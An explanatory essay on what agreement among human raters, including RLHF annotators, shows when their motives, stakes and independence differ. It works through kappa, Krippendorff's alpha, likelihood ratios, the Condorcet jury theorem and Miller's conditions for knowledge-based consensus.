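# Interpreting agreement among human raters when their motives differ

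## What do raters judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Raters are people who score items or choose between them; papers on AI more often call them "annotators" or "labellers". Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters working separately give the same answers about the same items. Researchers in psychology, medicine and political science use it to check their measurements, and developers of AI systems use it to check the human judgements on which they train their models. Raters who agree may like the same things, and other people may like them too. But raters can also give the same answer for different reasons, which a count of matching answers doesn't record.

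Suppose a publisher shows two short stories, A and B, to three people who do not confer, and all three choose A for different reasons. Ruth enjoyed it more. Daniel did not much like either story but thinks A will sell. Owen, who gets a bonus from the publisher if his choice matches the others', skimmed both and chose A because he thought most people would pick it.

Ruth, Daniel and Owen have different motives. A rater's motive is whatever their answer responds to: their own taste, a stated standard, the wishes of whoever requested the ratings, pay, the wish to save effort, or a stake in the result. A stake is narrower than pay, because it is a gain or loss for the rater that depends on which item comes out ahead. Owen has no stake, since his bonus would be the same if all three had chosen B. A literary agent who represents the author of story A would have one.

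A shared preference exists when most members of a population would choose A over B for what they value in it, leaving aside pay and stakes. The population here is presumably the publisher's readers, and Ruth's answer is the only direct observation of their taste. Daniel forecast what other people will buy. His forecast may be more informative than Ruth's enjoyment if he knows the trade, but it may be of very little use if he doesn't. Owen guessed about the other two. "Three out of three" therefore overstates what the publisher has learned, although none of this shows that readers would prefer B. The size of the overstatement depends on the raters' independence, that is, on whether one rater's answer would still help predict another's if the truth were already known.

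The same problem arises on a much larger scale in training AI systems. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. To improve its answers, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides this process into four steps. First, raters rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. Second, where several raters ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these rankings so that it can score any output, including those nobody rated. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model but relies on the same human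 comparisons. RLHF would treat the answers from Ruth, Daniel and Owen as three identical data points.

### What job the raters are doing

Developers seldom explain why a rater's answer should count. Coyne finds three reasons in the literature on RLHF, and agreement among raters means something different under each.

Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A good rater then answers as the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule one who doesn't. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When they chose raters, they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. If the remaining raters agree with one another, they have probably understood what the designers want. Their agreement is poor evidence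 of what the public prefers, because the selection turned away many of the people most likely to disagree.

Raters may instead give evidence. When the evidence concerns a plain fact, such as whether a summary contains a false date, agreement among people competent to judge suggests they are right. When it concerns what a community believes or prefers, Coyne thinks agreement scores are the wrong test of the ratings. If a community is divided on some question, a good sample of it will be divided too, and a developer who removed raters until the rest agreed would lose the information the ratings were meant to provide.

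Finally, raters may hold a kind of authority. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose choice gives the designers a reason to act, whether or not that choice is correct by some outside standard. High agreement among such raters means only that an option won by a wide margin. The raters don't need to converge, because a narrow majority might settle the matter equally well, though Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point and leaves the right method of counting open.

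Ratings that show whether people share a preference are evidence about a community. Coyne is right that low agreement does not make such ratings bad, but if nearly everyone in a fair sample chooses A out of taste, that near-unanimity is itself the finding. The publisher then wants to know the share of readers who choose A, with some idea of how they were sampled, rather than a score that measures how consistent the raters are.

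A single project can mix these jobs unintentionally. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater given those words could reasonably apply company policy, personal conviction or community standards. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement in this field is often low, though he infers this from the wording of published instructions and did not interview raters. If he is right, some of the matching ratings will come from one person reporting her own view and another guessing at the company's.

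### Asking for an opinion, or imposing a standard

The wording of the instructions can strongly influence which motive guides raters' judgments. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for each rater's own view, from prescriptive instructions, which ask raters to set their own views aside and apply one standard. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, while someone who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones, which work like a very detailed opinion survey. When raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. When they disagree under descriptive instructions, they may hold different beliefs or some may have been careless, and researchers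 can't tell which from the labels alone.

To see how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 raters, randomly split into three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition. The average rate of agreement was 73.9 per cent in the first group, 93.7 per cent in the second and 72.5 per cent in the control group.

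The groups came from the same pool and worked under the same terms of pay, so the extra 20 points of agreement came from the guidelines. If the researchers had published only the 93.7 per cent, a reader could easily have taken it for a consensus about hatefulness. The word "criteria" and a one-sentence definition had almost no effect on the control group, whose members apparently fell back on their own opinions. The design exaggerates the contrast because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. Opinions on ordinary posts would probably have differed less.

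Raters who are told to give their own opinion may still be influenced by other interests. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to say whose agreement about art should count. His answer was the joint verdict of critics with good sense, delicacy of perception, practice, wide comparison, and freedom from all prejudice, which for him included personal interest. A critic judging a work meant for the public has to forget that he is the author's friend, enemy or rival, and the taste of one who cannot "loses all credit and authority". By this rule Owen's vote should not count, and Daniel's should count only to the extent that he was judging the story rather than its prospects.

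Hume did not expect even good critics to agree on everything. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought it pointless to ask which preference is right, because the difference lies in temperament and nobody is at fault. He was also wary of agreement expressed in general terms. Everybody praises elegance and condemns affectation because the words themselves imply praise and blame, but this "seeming unanimity" disappears when critics judge particular works. Similarly, raters may all favour the more "helpful" answer but disagree about which answer that is.

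It is hard to tell whether a critic is unprejudiced. Hume replied that this is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. He also put some trust in time, since people still admired Homer after two thousand years, when envy of the man could no longer affect their judgement. His reply works only if critics are tested for prejudice independently of their verdicts. A publisher who decides that critics are unprejudiced because they like the right books has created the agreement he reports. So has a developer who hires raters because they agree with him and then points to how well they agree.

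### From matching answers to a score

Suppose Ruth and Daniel then compare 100 pairs of stories. Both choose A in 45 pairs and B in 35. They disagree on the remaining 20, where Ruth chooses A in 10 and Daniel chooses A in the other 10. They agree on 80 of the 100 pairs, so their observed agreement is 0.80.

Some of those matches would have happened anyway. Each of them chose A 55 times and B 45 times. If both had kept to those proportions but picked with no regard to the stories at all, they would both have landed on A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both on B with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. An agreement score is a number for how often raters give the same answer, usually with a correction for chance of this kind. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

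κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ruth and Daniel that gives (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.295 / 0.495, or about 0.60, which means they covered about 60 per cent of the distance between chance agreement and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means the raters never differ, 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

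The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If observed agreement stays at 0.80 but both raters choose A in 75 pairs and B in only 5, with the other 20 split evenly as before, each rater chooses A 85 times in 100. Chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa drops to about 0.22. In comparisons between two texts, a researcher can mostly avoid this by shuffling which text is labelled A, which keeps chance agreement near one half. Yes-or-no labels can't be shuffled this way. The same effect appears in the hate-speech experiment, where Röttger and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, an extension to many raters. The group that gave its own opinion had 73.9 per cent agreement but a kappa of only 0.20, which implies chance agreement of about 67 per cent. Kappa was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the control group.

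Krippendorff's alpha, the other score that researchers commonly report, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among agreement scores, that alpha works for any number of raters, allows for raters skipping some items, and can count small disagreements less than large ones. If Ruth gives a story four stars and Daniel gives it five, a researcher can count that as a smaller disagreement than one star against five. Cohen's kappa in its basic form treats both disagreements the same.

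For the table of 100 pairs, alpha is 0.598 and kappa is 0.596. With two raters and no missing answers, the two measures are roughly equal when the raters use each label about as often as each other, though James describes them as mathematically equivalent. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, while alpha pools everyone's answers. If Ruth chose A in all 20 disputed pairs, alpha would stay at 0.598 but kappa would rise to 0.61. This is odd, because Ruth would now lean consistently towards A and Daniel towards B.

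The political scientists Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran into the problem of lopsided labels when they re-coded samples of 100 texts from each of 14 published studies for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Each of them labelled every text separately. Pairs of coders agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether a text concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. They agreed 90 per cent of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37 because few texts in that sample deserved the label. Nakamura and colleagues warn that with so few positive cases, changing a single label can move alpha dramatically. James therefore recommends that researchers publish a confidence interval with the score and report how common each label was. The customary verbal grades ("moderate", "substantial") come from a 1977 scale, and James notes that researchers do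 not universally accept its thresholds.

A more basic reason for caution when the subject is taste is that expected kappa can be zero even when the public shares a preference. Suppose a public divides 60 to 40 in favour of A on every pair, and two raters drawn at random from it answer honestly. They will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.16). But chance agreement, given that each chooses A 60 per cent of the time, is also 52 per cent, so their expected kappa is zero. By the definition above, this public has a shared preference for A on every pair, yet a project manager who went by kappa would discard the data.

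### Agreement for the wrong reason

The opposite failure is a respectable score from raters who haven't read the texts. Suppose two new raters replace Ruth and Daniel and simply choose the longer text in each pair. In 60 of the 100 pairs one text is visibly longer, A in 35 and B in 25, and the raters agree on all 60. In the other 40 the lengths are too close to call, so each rater independently tosses a coin. On average, that adds ten pairs in which both choose A, ten in which both choose B and 20 in which they differ, ten each way. The totals are 45, 35 and 20, which gives the same table as before and the same kappa of 0.60. If the lengths had differed visibly in every pair, the two would have agreed on all 100, probably more than two attentive readers would.

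In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if it can be repeated with the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that ratings are measurements and need checking for both. Agreement between raters bears on reliability, but they consider it a mistake to treat agreement as proof of validity, since raters can misunderstand a concept in the same way or share the same flawed assumption. The two raters who choose by length are fairly reliable, but their choices don't measure which stories people enjoy unless people happen to enjoy long stories.

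Real raters do take such shortcuts. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects, and some described colleagues who judged a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it closely. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters can also agree on flawed labels without being hasty or lazy. In an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for AI in education, raters labelling student engagement may agree very well while consistently missing students who are engaged but quiet.

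Machine raters can be almost perfectly consistent. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored the same texts in five separate passes. The intraclass correlation, a reliability score for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.994 and 0.996. The researchers rightly concluded that consistent scores are not necessarily valid. Five passes by one model are also closer to one rater answering five times than to five raters answering once each.

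Better rules can, up to a point, help raters agree more while still measuring the intended concept. Nakamura and colleagues took a task on which their own agreement was poor, with an alpha of about 0.27, wrote clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again. Alpha rose to 0.64. The three coders had also written the study and seen the texts before, so part of the gain may be familiarity, although most of the recent language models they tested also moved closer to the human labels under the new rules. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the easiest way to make raters agree is to replace judgement with a mechanical procedure, such as counting a keyword, but that such a procedure usually stops measuring the intended concept. The rule "choose the longer text", for example, would produce high agreement even if length had little to do with the concept.

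People can also disagree and both be right. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. When the barrel is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. If someone had asked the two men to name the wine's fault, they would not have agreed at all. The key showed that both were right because it was evidence independent of their verdicts, which any claim of validity needs.

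Harvey and colleagues list several ways to look for it, and some would catch the length-counters much better than others. Asking the same raters again a few weeks later (test-retest reliability) would not expose them, because they would repeat every choice in the 60 clear pairs and only the coin tosses would come out differently. Checking discriminant validity, which means looking for a link between the ratings and something they ought not to depend on, would expose them, because a word count would show that the longer text won every clear pair. The publisher would still have to consider whether longer stories are sometimes better because there is more in them, and that takes pairs in which the longer story is not the better one.

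A check of predictive validity tests whether the ratings forecast some later outcome, so its result can depend on which outcome the publisher chooses. Daniel may well be the best rater of the three if the outcome is sales, while Ruth may be the best if it is how many readers finish the story and look for another by the same author. Both outcomes are real, but only the second comes close to what readers value in a story.

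Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement and tried to get it high, though several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels. They still reported it because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid. Ten interviews, all with researchers in North America, cannot establish how common this is, but they do suggest that researchers may publish a kappa to satisfy reviewers, whatever they privately think of its value.

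## How strongly does agreement support a shared preference?

The publisher cannot work out from a kappa of 0.60 how much more likely it has become that readers prefer story A. That requires a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let H be the hypothesis that most of the publisher's readers prefer A. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on H after the ratings equal the odds before them multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

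The probabilities in this example are invented. A rater who judges by taste says A with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one such answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If three such raters judge independently and all say A, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A publisher who started at even odds would then put the probability of H at 98.5 per cent.

A rater with a stake in A, such as the literary agent who represents its author, says A with probability 0.95 whether H is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the agent's praise isn't evidence for or against the story. The ratio would still be 1 if a thousand such agents said A.

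The figure of 0.8 assumes that readers divide four to one. If they divide only 60 to 40, like the public whose expected kappa came out at zero, each honest answer has a ratio of 1.5 and three together have a ratio of about 3.4. Passing 64 would take eleven unanimous raters. A small panel can therefore be weak evidence even when everyone on it is honest, because the preference is mild.

### When nobody knows the raters' motives

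The publisher usually won't know which raters have a stake in A. Suppose each rater separately has an even chance of judging by taste or having a stake in A. A rater then says A with probability 0.875 if H is true (halfway between 0.8 and 0.95) and 0.575 if it is false (halfway between 0.2 and 0.95). The likelihood ratio for one answer of A drops from 4 to about 1.5. For three such answers it drops from 64 to about 3.5, which raises a starting probability of 50 per cent to about 78 per cent. More raters can make up for this drop. If ten raters all say A, the ratio is about 67.

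More raters are much less help if they all have the same unknown motive. Perhaps the publisher hired the whole panel through one agency, and there is an even chance that this agency represents the author of A. Either all the raters judge by taste or all of them have a stake. For three raters the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) = 0.685 / 0.433, or about 1.6

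The ratio peaks at two raters and then falls towards 1, reaching about 1.2 at ten raters. Each additional vote for A after the second therefore makes the panel less convincing.

| Raters, all saying A | All judge by taste | Separate even chance of a stake for each rater | One even chance of a stake for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
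| 10 | about 1 million | 67 | 1.2 |

The reason is that honest raters sometimes differ. Even if H is true, ten people judging by taste will all say A only about 11 per cent of the time, while ten people with a stake in A will do so about 60 per cent of the time. The publisher therefore learns mostly about the raters' motives from a unanimous vote. If H had a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand, the chance that the raters have a stake rises from 50 per cent to 77 per cent after three votes for A and to 92 per cent after ten.

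A few votes for B would strengthen the case for H. On the same assumptions, a nine-to-one split for A gives a ratio of 1.9, eight to two gives 5, and seven to three gives about 19. People with a stake in A would hardly ever cast three votes for B, so the publisher can be fairly sure that the panel judged by taste, and its majority chose A. The votes for B count against H, but in this case they are stronger evidence that the panel was honest.

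In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated the same effect for police line-ups. Using experiments with simulated crimes, they put a witness's chance of identifying a guilty suspect at 52 per cent and estimated the chance of picking an innocent one at about 13 per cent. They then supposed that a few line-ups are so badly run that every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased in this way and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. If one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

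In the publisher's example, the chance of a shared stake was one in two, and a sceptic could fairly object that this number was chosen to produce the result. The line-up figures answer that objection well, because there a very small chance of a shared fault is enough once the witnesses are numerous and unanimous. Gunn and colleagues assume that the fault affects all the witnesses, but they admit that the police might run the procedure properly for some and badly for others, which would weaken the result.

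Gunn and colleagues also find a precedent in the Talmud, by which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges condemned. The Talmud's reason is that sentence must wait until the next day, in the hope that new points for the defence will turn up. The statistical reading is modern, although 23 unanimous witnesses in the paper's line-up model would indeed leave guilt barely more likely than innocence.

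Unanimity isn't always suspicious. Derek Abbott, one of the researchers, gave a counterexample in a University of Adelaide press release, *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), saying that witnesses held hostage by the suspect for a month ought to agree about who he is. The publisher's model gives a similar result. If 99 per cent of readers would choose A when H is true, and only 1 per cent when it is false, the ratio for a panel with one unknown motive rises slowly, from 2.0 with one rater to 2.1 with three and 2.5 with ten. Extra votes weaken the case only when people with a stake are more uniform than people judging by taste. So a unanimous panel deserves more suspicion when the two stories are close in merit than when one is clearly very bad.

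### Ratings against interest

Publishers would soon stop trusting an agent who always praised her own client, and most people with a stake probably let the story influence them a little. Suppose, then, that a rater with a stake in A says A with probability 0.99 if H is true and 0.90 if it is false. (These numbers are also made up.) The ratio is now 1.1 instead of 1. If two raters with the same stake both say A, the ratio is 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.2. The publisher would need about 25 of them, all saying A, to reach a ratio of 11.

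Agreement between just two raters can be strong evidence if their stakes are opposed. Suppose a second agent represents the author of B and mirrors the first. She says B with probability 0.99 if H is false and 0.90 if it is true, so she says A with probability 0.01 if H is false and 0.10 if it is true. She is therefore ten times as likely to say A if H is true. If both agents say A, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 × 10 = 11, and nearly all of it comes from the agent who spoke against her interest.

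Votes like hers are rare. Even if H is true, the two agents will each back their own client in 89 per cent of cases, and that result has a ratio of exactly 1. They will both say A in about 10 per cent of cases. A publisher who relied on opposed agents would therefore get many uninformative disagreements and an occasional strong result.

The publisher also has to be right about the stakes. Suppose there is one chance in twenty that the second agent has a stake in A rather than B, perhaps because she is about to take on A's author as a client. Her vote for A then has a probability of 0.1445 if H is true and 0.0545 if it is false, and the ratio for that vote falls from 10 to about 2.7. A vote against interest is so unlikely that even a small chance of a hidden motive is a serious alternative to the story's merit as an explanation. As with Hume's critics, somebody has to establish the stakes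 from evidence other than the votes. Bridging algorithms, which give more weight to approval from people who usually disagree, apply a similar idea to large numbers of raters whose stakes nobody has recorded.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem assumes that each member of a group has the same probability, greater than one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their answers are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member has a 0.8 probability of being right, the probability for a majority is 0.896 in a group of three and 0.988 in a group of eleven. If each member is right less than half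 the time, the majority is less likely to be right than any one member, and larger groups do worse.

The theorem can fail when raters have undisclosed stakes, even if the raters are independent. On the panel where each rater separately has an even chance of a stake in A, each says B with a probability of only 0.425 if H is false, so a large panel will pick A by a majority whichever story readers prefer. The size of the majority is still informative, because the share of votes for A will be close to 87.5 per cent if H is true and 57.5 per cent if it is false. But the publisher can use that difference only if it knows roughly how many raters have a stake.

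Independence is the more troublesome requirement. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argued in 2013 that its classical form is hard to defend because voters are exposed to common causes. For example, all the raters may have read A in a clean typescript and B in a bad photocopy, or taken the same hint from the wording of the question. Their errors can then be correlated even if they have never met. Even given the truth about H, one rater's vote helps to predict another's, because the same photocopy or wording influenced both.

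Statisticians have a rule of thumb for what this costs. If every pair among n raters has the same correlation ρ, the average of their answers varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent raters would. That number is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten raters whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent raters. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 here. A publisher with money for a hundred ratings would do much better to spend it on finding raters who have less in common.

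The formula's ρ is the correlation between raters that remains once the truth of H is fixed, so it would be a mistake to take it from an agreement score. Independent raters who judge by taste agree partly because they are responding to the same fact about readers, which is desirable. In the constructed model, if H is initially as likely to be true as false, two such raters agree 68 per cent of the time and have an expected kappa of 0.36, although their ρ is zero. The publisher can't observe ρ without knowing the truth in at least some cases. ρ can also depend on whether H is true. For the panel with one unknown motive, it is about 0.05 if H is true and 0.58 if H is false. An effective number is therefore a fair guide to how much an average will vary, but it isn't a substitute for the likelihood ratio.

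Experiments show that people also lose independence in a much more ordinary way, by seeing one another's answers. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to nearly 2,000 paid online participants. On average, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65 per cent of individual answers. The crowd did worse when participants saw its current answer before giving their own than when they saw no answers. Showing the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made little difference. The harm seems to have come from showing participants what looked like a settled verdict, as many rating websites do.

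Those questions had right answers, but social influence also affects choices based on taste. Simoiu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which more than 14,000 people could download any of 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without knowing what others had chosen. Stronger social influence made hits bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When people could see others' choices, a song's popularity depended partly on what early listeners happened to pick.

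A rater's agreement can still be informative after someone else has influenced them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a second person's agreement counts only to the extent that they would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. In other words, the likelihood ratio must be above 1. Followers who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's word, but someone who thinks critically about an opinion and would have rejected a bad one does add something. Owen's vote has some value if he reads both stories after hearing Ruth's view, but none if he copies her answer to earn his bonus.

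### How people read agreement

People treat agreement as evidence, and *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows that in favourable conditions they are right to, even when they know nothing about how competent the informants are. The researchers simulated very large numbers of informants, ranging from little better than chance to nearly perfect, who answered either a multiple-choice question or one that asked for a number. They sorted the informants into groups of between 3 and 100 and varied the mix of good and bad ones. In every mix, answers that more informants shared were more likely to be correct. The informants who gave those answers also tended to be more competent, but that link was weaker and depended heavily on the mix.

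All of this assumes, as Pfänder and colleagues state openly, that the informants answer independently and have no systematic bias. When the answer was a number, for instance, each informant's guesses were centred on the truth, and competent informants' guesses fell closer to it. Under these assumptions, close agreement almost certainly means that the answers are accurate. If everyone's guesses were centred on the same wrong number, close agreement would be just as common, but the group would be wrong.

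They then ran six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain to test whether people reason this way. In the first, participants saw several players' guesses in an unexplained game and estimated the right answer. The participants' average confidence was 4.56 on a 7-point scale when the guesses were close together and 3.19 when they were scattered.

The third experiment introduced a financial stake. Participants read three experts' forecasts of a share price. One group learned that the experts had no financial interest in the forecast. The other learned that all three had invested in the share and would gain if people believed in a certain price, which was the centre of their forecasts. Close agreement raised the experts' perceived accuracy by 1.88 points on a 7-point scale when they were disinterested, and by 0.89 points when they shared the stake. Participants therefore discounted the agreement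 by about half, which was probably not enough, because Pfänder and colleagues designed the stake so that agreement would provide little evidence of accuracy.

The fifth experiment used a choice among three investments. Participants judged how likely one adviser was to have made the best recommendation in four situations, ranging from the other two advisers uniting against him to all three agreeing. Each step towards full agreement raised the judged likelihood by 12.34 percentage points if the advisers were disinterested, and by 9.33 points if all three had already put money into the same option. The second increase is only about a quarter smaller than the first, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

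The smaller discount is odd, because the fifth experiment gave participants a better reason to be suspicious of a majority. They knew that all three advisers had invested in the same option, but not which one. When two advisers recommended one option and the third recommended another, the two were most likely promoting their investment and the third was speaking against his own interest. By the reasoning about opposed agents, the third adviser deserved extra trust, but on average participants still trusted an adviser more when more of the others agreed with him. They may have missed this point or assumed that professional advisers invest in what they think is best. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

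Participants did not discount agreement reached after discussion. In the second experiment, they were slightly more confident when the players had talked at length beforehand (4.03 on the 7-point scale) than when they had answered independently (3.78). Pfänder and colleagues note that this may be reasonable, since groups that discuss a problem often do better than groups that don't. In the fourth experiment, where every informant was independent and unbiased, participants gave agreement less weight than was mathematically justified. So people seem to undervalue agreement among disinterested strangers and overvalue it among people with a common stake. The experiments used fictional informants and matters of fact, so they don't show whether people make the same errors about taste.

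### Miller's three conditions

Outsiders seldom know the probabilities that a likelihood ratio requires. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller proposes another method for people who can't check a claim themselves but want to judge whether experts agree on it because they know it to be true. They can look for the best explanation of the agreement, which might be knowledge, luck, a bias that misleads everyone, or a decision to present a united front. For example, leading geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses in a report on atomic radiation that the US National Academy of Sciences published in 1956, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

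Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation of agreement when three conditions all hold, and the more fully they hold, the stronger the inference. The first is social calibration, which means that the people who agree share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo may have failed this test, since its delegates endorsed phrases such as "reproductive rights" that parties could interpret differently. The second is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that several kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion. The third is social diversity, which means that people with different backgrounds, employers and interests share the view.

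He defends the diversity condition with a thought experiment in which scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and population studies, chemical analyses and other research all seem to support them. Then it comes out that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. In the constructed model's terms, the whole panel turns out to have the same motive.

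The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had already argued that widespread agreement among people with no common interest or bias is best explained by knowledge, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if many different biases all led to the same answer. Miller replies that such coincidences do happen. For about thirty years doctors wrongly believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and three influences with little in common all favoured this mistake: a prominent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial explanation in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients had to keep taking.

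He also points out that if each of 100 people has a 0.95 probability of holding a view, all 100 will hold it only about 0.6 per cent of the time, but at least 90 will hold it almost 99 per cent of the time. Since real consensus nearly always has a few dissenters, Tucker can't rely on how improbable complete unanimity would be.

The publisher's model supports Miller against Tucker. Suppose the panel consists of the agent for the author of A, a printer who earns more if A is chosen because it is the longer book, and the author's cousin. They have different backgrounds and interests, but each has a stake in A. If those stakes determine their votes, the likelihood ratio is 1. Two agents from the same office with opposed stakes would be far less diverse in the usual sense, but could give a ratio of 11. Miller does ask for diversity in respects that might affect the answer, such as financial ties,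 but even there the interests must be opposed, not just different.

In a later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller describes a disagreement with Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that strict methods for weighing evidence can take the place of diversity in Miller's account. Stegenga accepts that diverse groups tend to consider more of the evidence, but he holds that a group could do so without being diverse, and that too much diversity may make it harder to reach a disciplined assessment. His position is reasonable for questions about cancer, where the evidence exists apart from the scientists, but much weaker for ratings of stories, where the raters' own responses are most of the evidence. Judging what those responses are worth as evidence requires asking who the raters are and what they stand to gain.

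### From facts to taste

Miller wrote about scientists, and his calibration condition needs the most adjustment for ratings of taste. He discusses Steve Fuller, for whom a survey of random people is the standard case of merely accidental agreement, because each person answers for their own reasons and may understand the question differently. But one reader may love the plot and another the prose, and they still share a preference for A. What raters do need to share is the question. Ruth answered "which did I enjoy?" and Daniel answered "which will sell?", so their matching votes fail the test. (Raters who answer the same question can still agree only because their beliefs and values differ in ways that cancel out.)

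The publisher can look for consilience, or agreement between different kinds of evidence, by checking whether the people who chose A also finished it, recommended it to friends or paid for the author's next story. A diverse panel helps expose raters' stakes, but diversity doesn't make the panel representative. A bishop, a plumber and a professional footballer may be a poor sample of people who buy short stories.

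A theorem about correct answers can apply to taste because H is a statement of fact about a population. If the publisher draws readers at random and each answers honestly, the probability that any one of them chooses the majority's favourite is the majority's share, which is above one half by definition. This meets Condorcet's requirement of competence, and the vote he describes becomes an opinion poll. In his review, Miller repeats a common complaint that nobody can tell in real cases whether voters are independent and better than chance. For honest ratings of taste, the publisher can satisfy both requirements by sampling at random and keeping the raters apart, but sampling can't make the raters honest.

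Knowing what most readers prefer is different from knowing what a particular reader will like. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2017) models how much other people's opinions improve a prediction of your own enjoyment. In the model, this depends on how sharply you discriminate between good and bad items, how diverse the other people are, and how similar their tastes are to yours. Diversity helps because individual quirks then tend to cancel out in the average. Similarity matters because averaging the opinions of people whose tastes are nothing like yours gives an accurate measure of their tastes rather than yours.

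*Taste Test*, published by the business school IESE in IESE Insight, describes two laboratory studies of how well other people's opinions predict what a person will like. In one, 108 people listened to music from many genres and rated how much they liked each piece and how familiar it was. In the other, people watched clips from short films, predicted how much they would enjoy the whole films, and returned a week later to watch and rate them. In both studies, a simple average of other participants' judgments was a good guide to what a given person would like, and a well-chosen group of about 10 to 15 people could be enough. Almost any outside opinions helped people who hardly knew the kind of music or film they were judging, but people who knew it well did better with advice from those with similar taste.

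People appear to sense this. In *Receiving advice on matters of taste*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2011) ran four studies in which participants chose music based on recommendations. Participants who discriminated sharply between pieces tended to seek an adviser with similar taste instead of following the majority, and they did so more than less discriminating participants.

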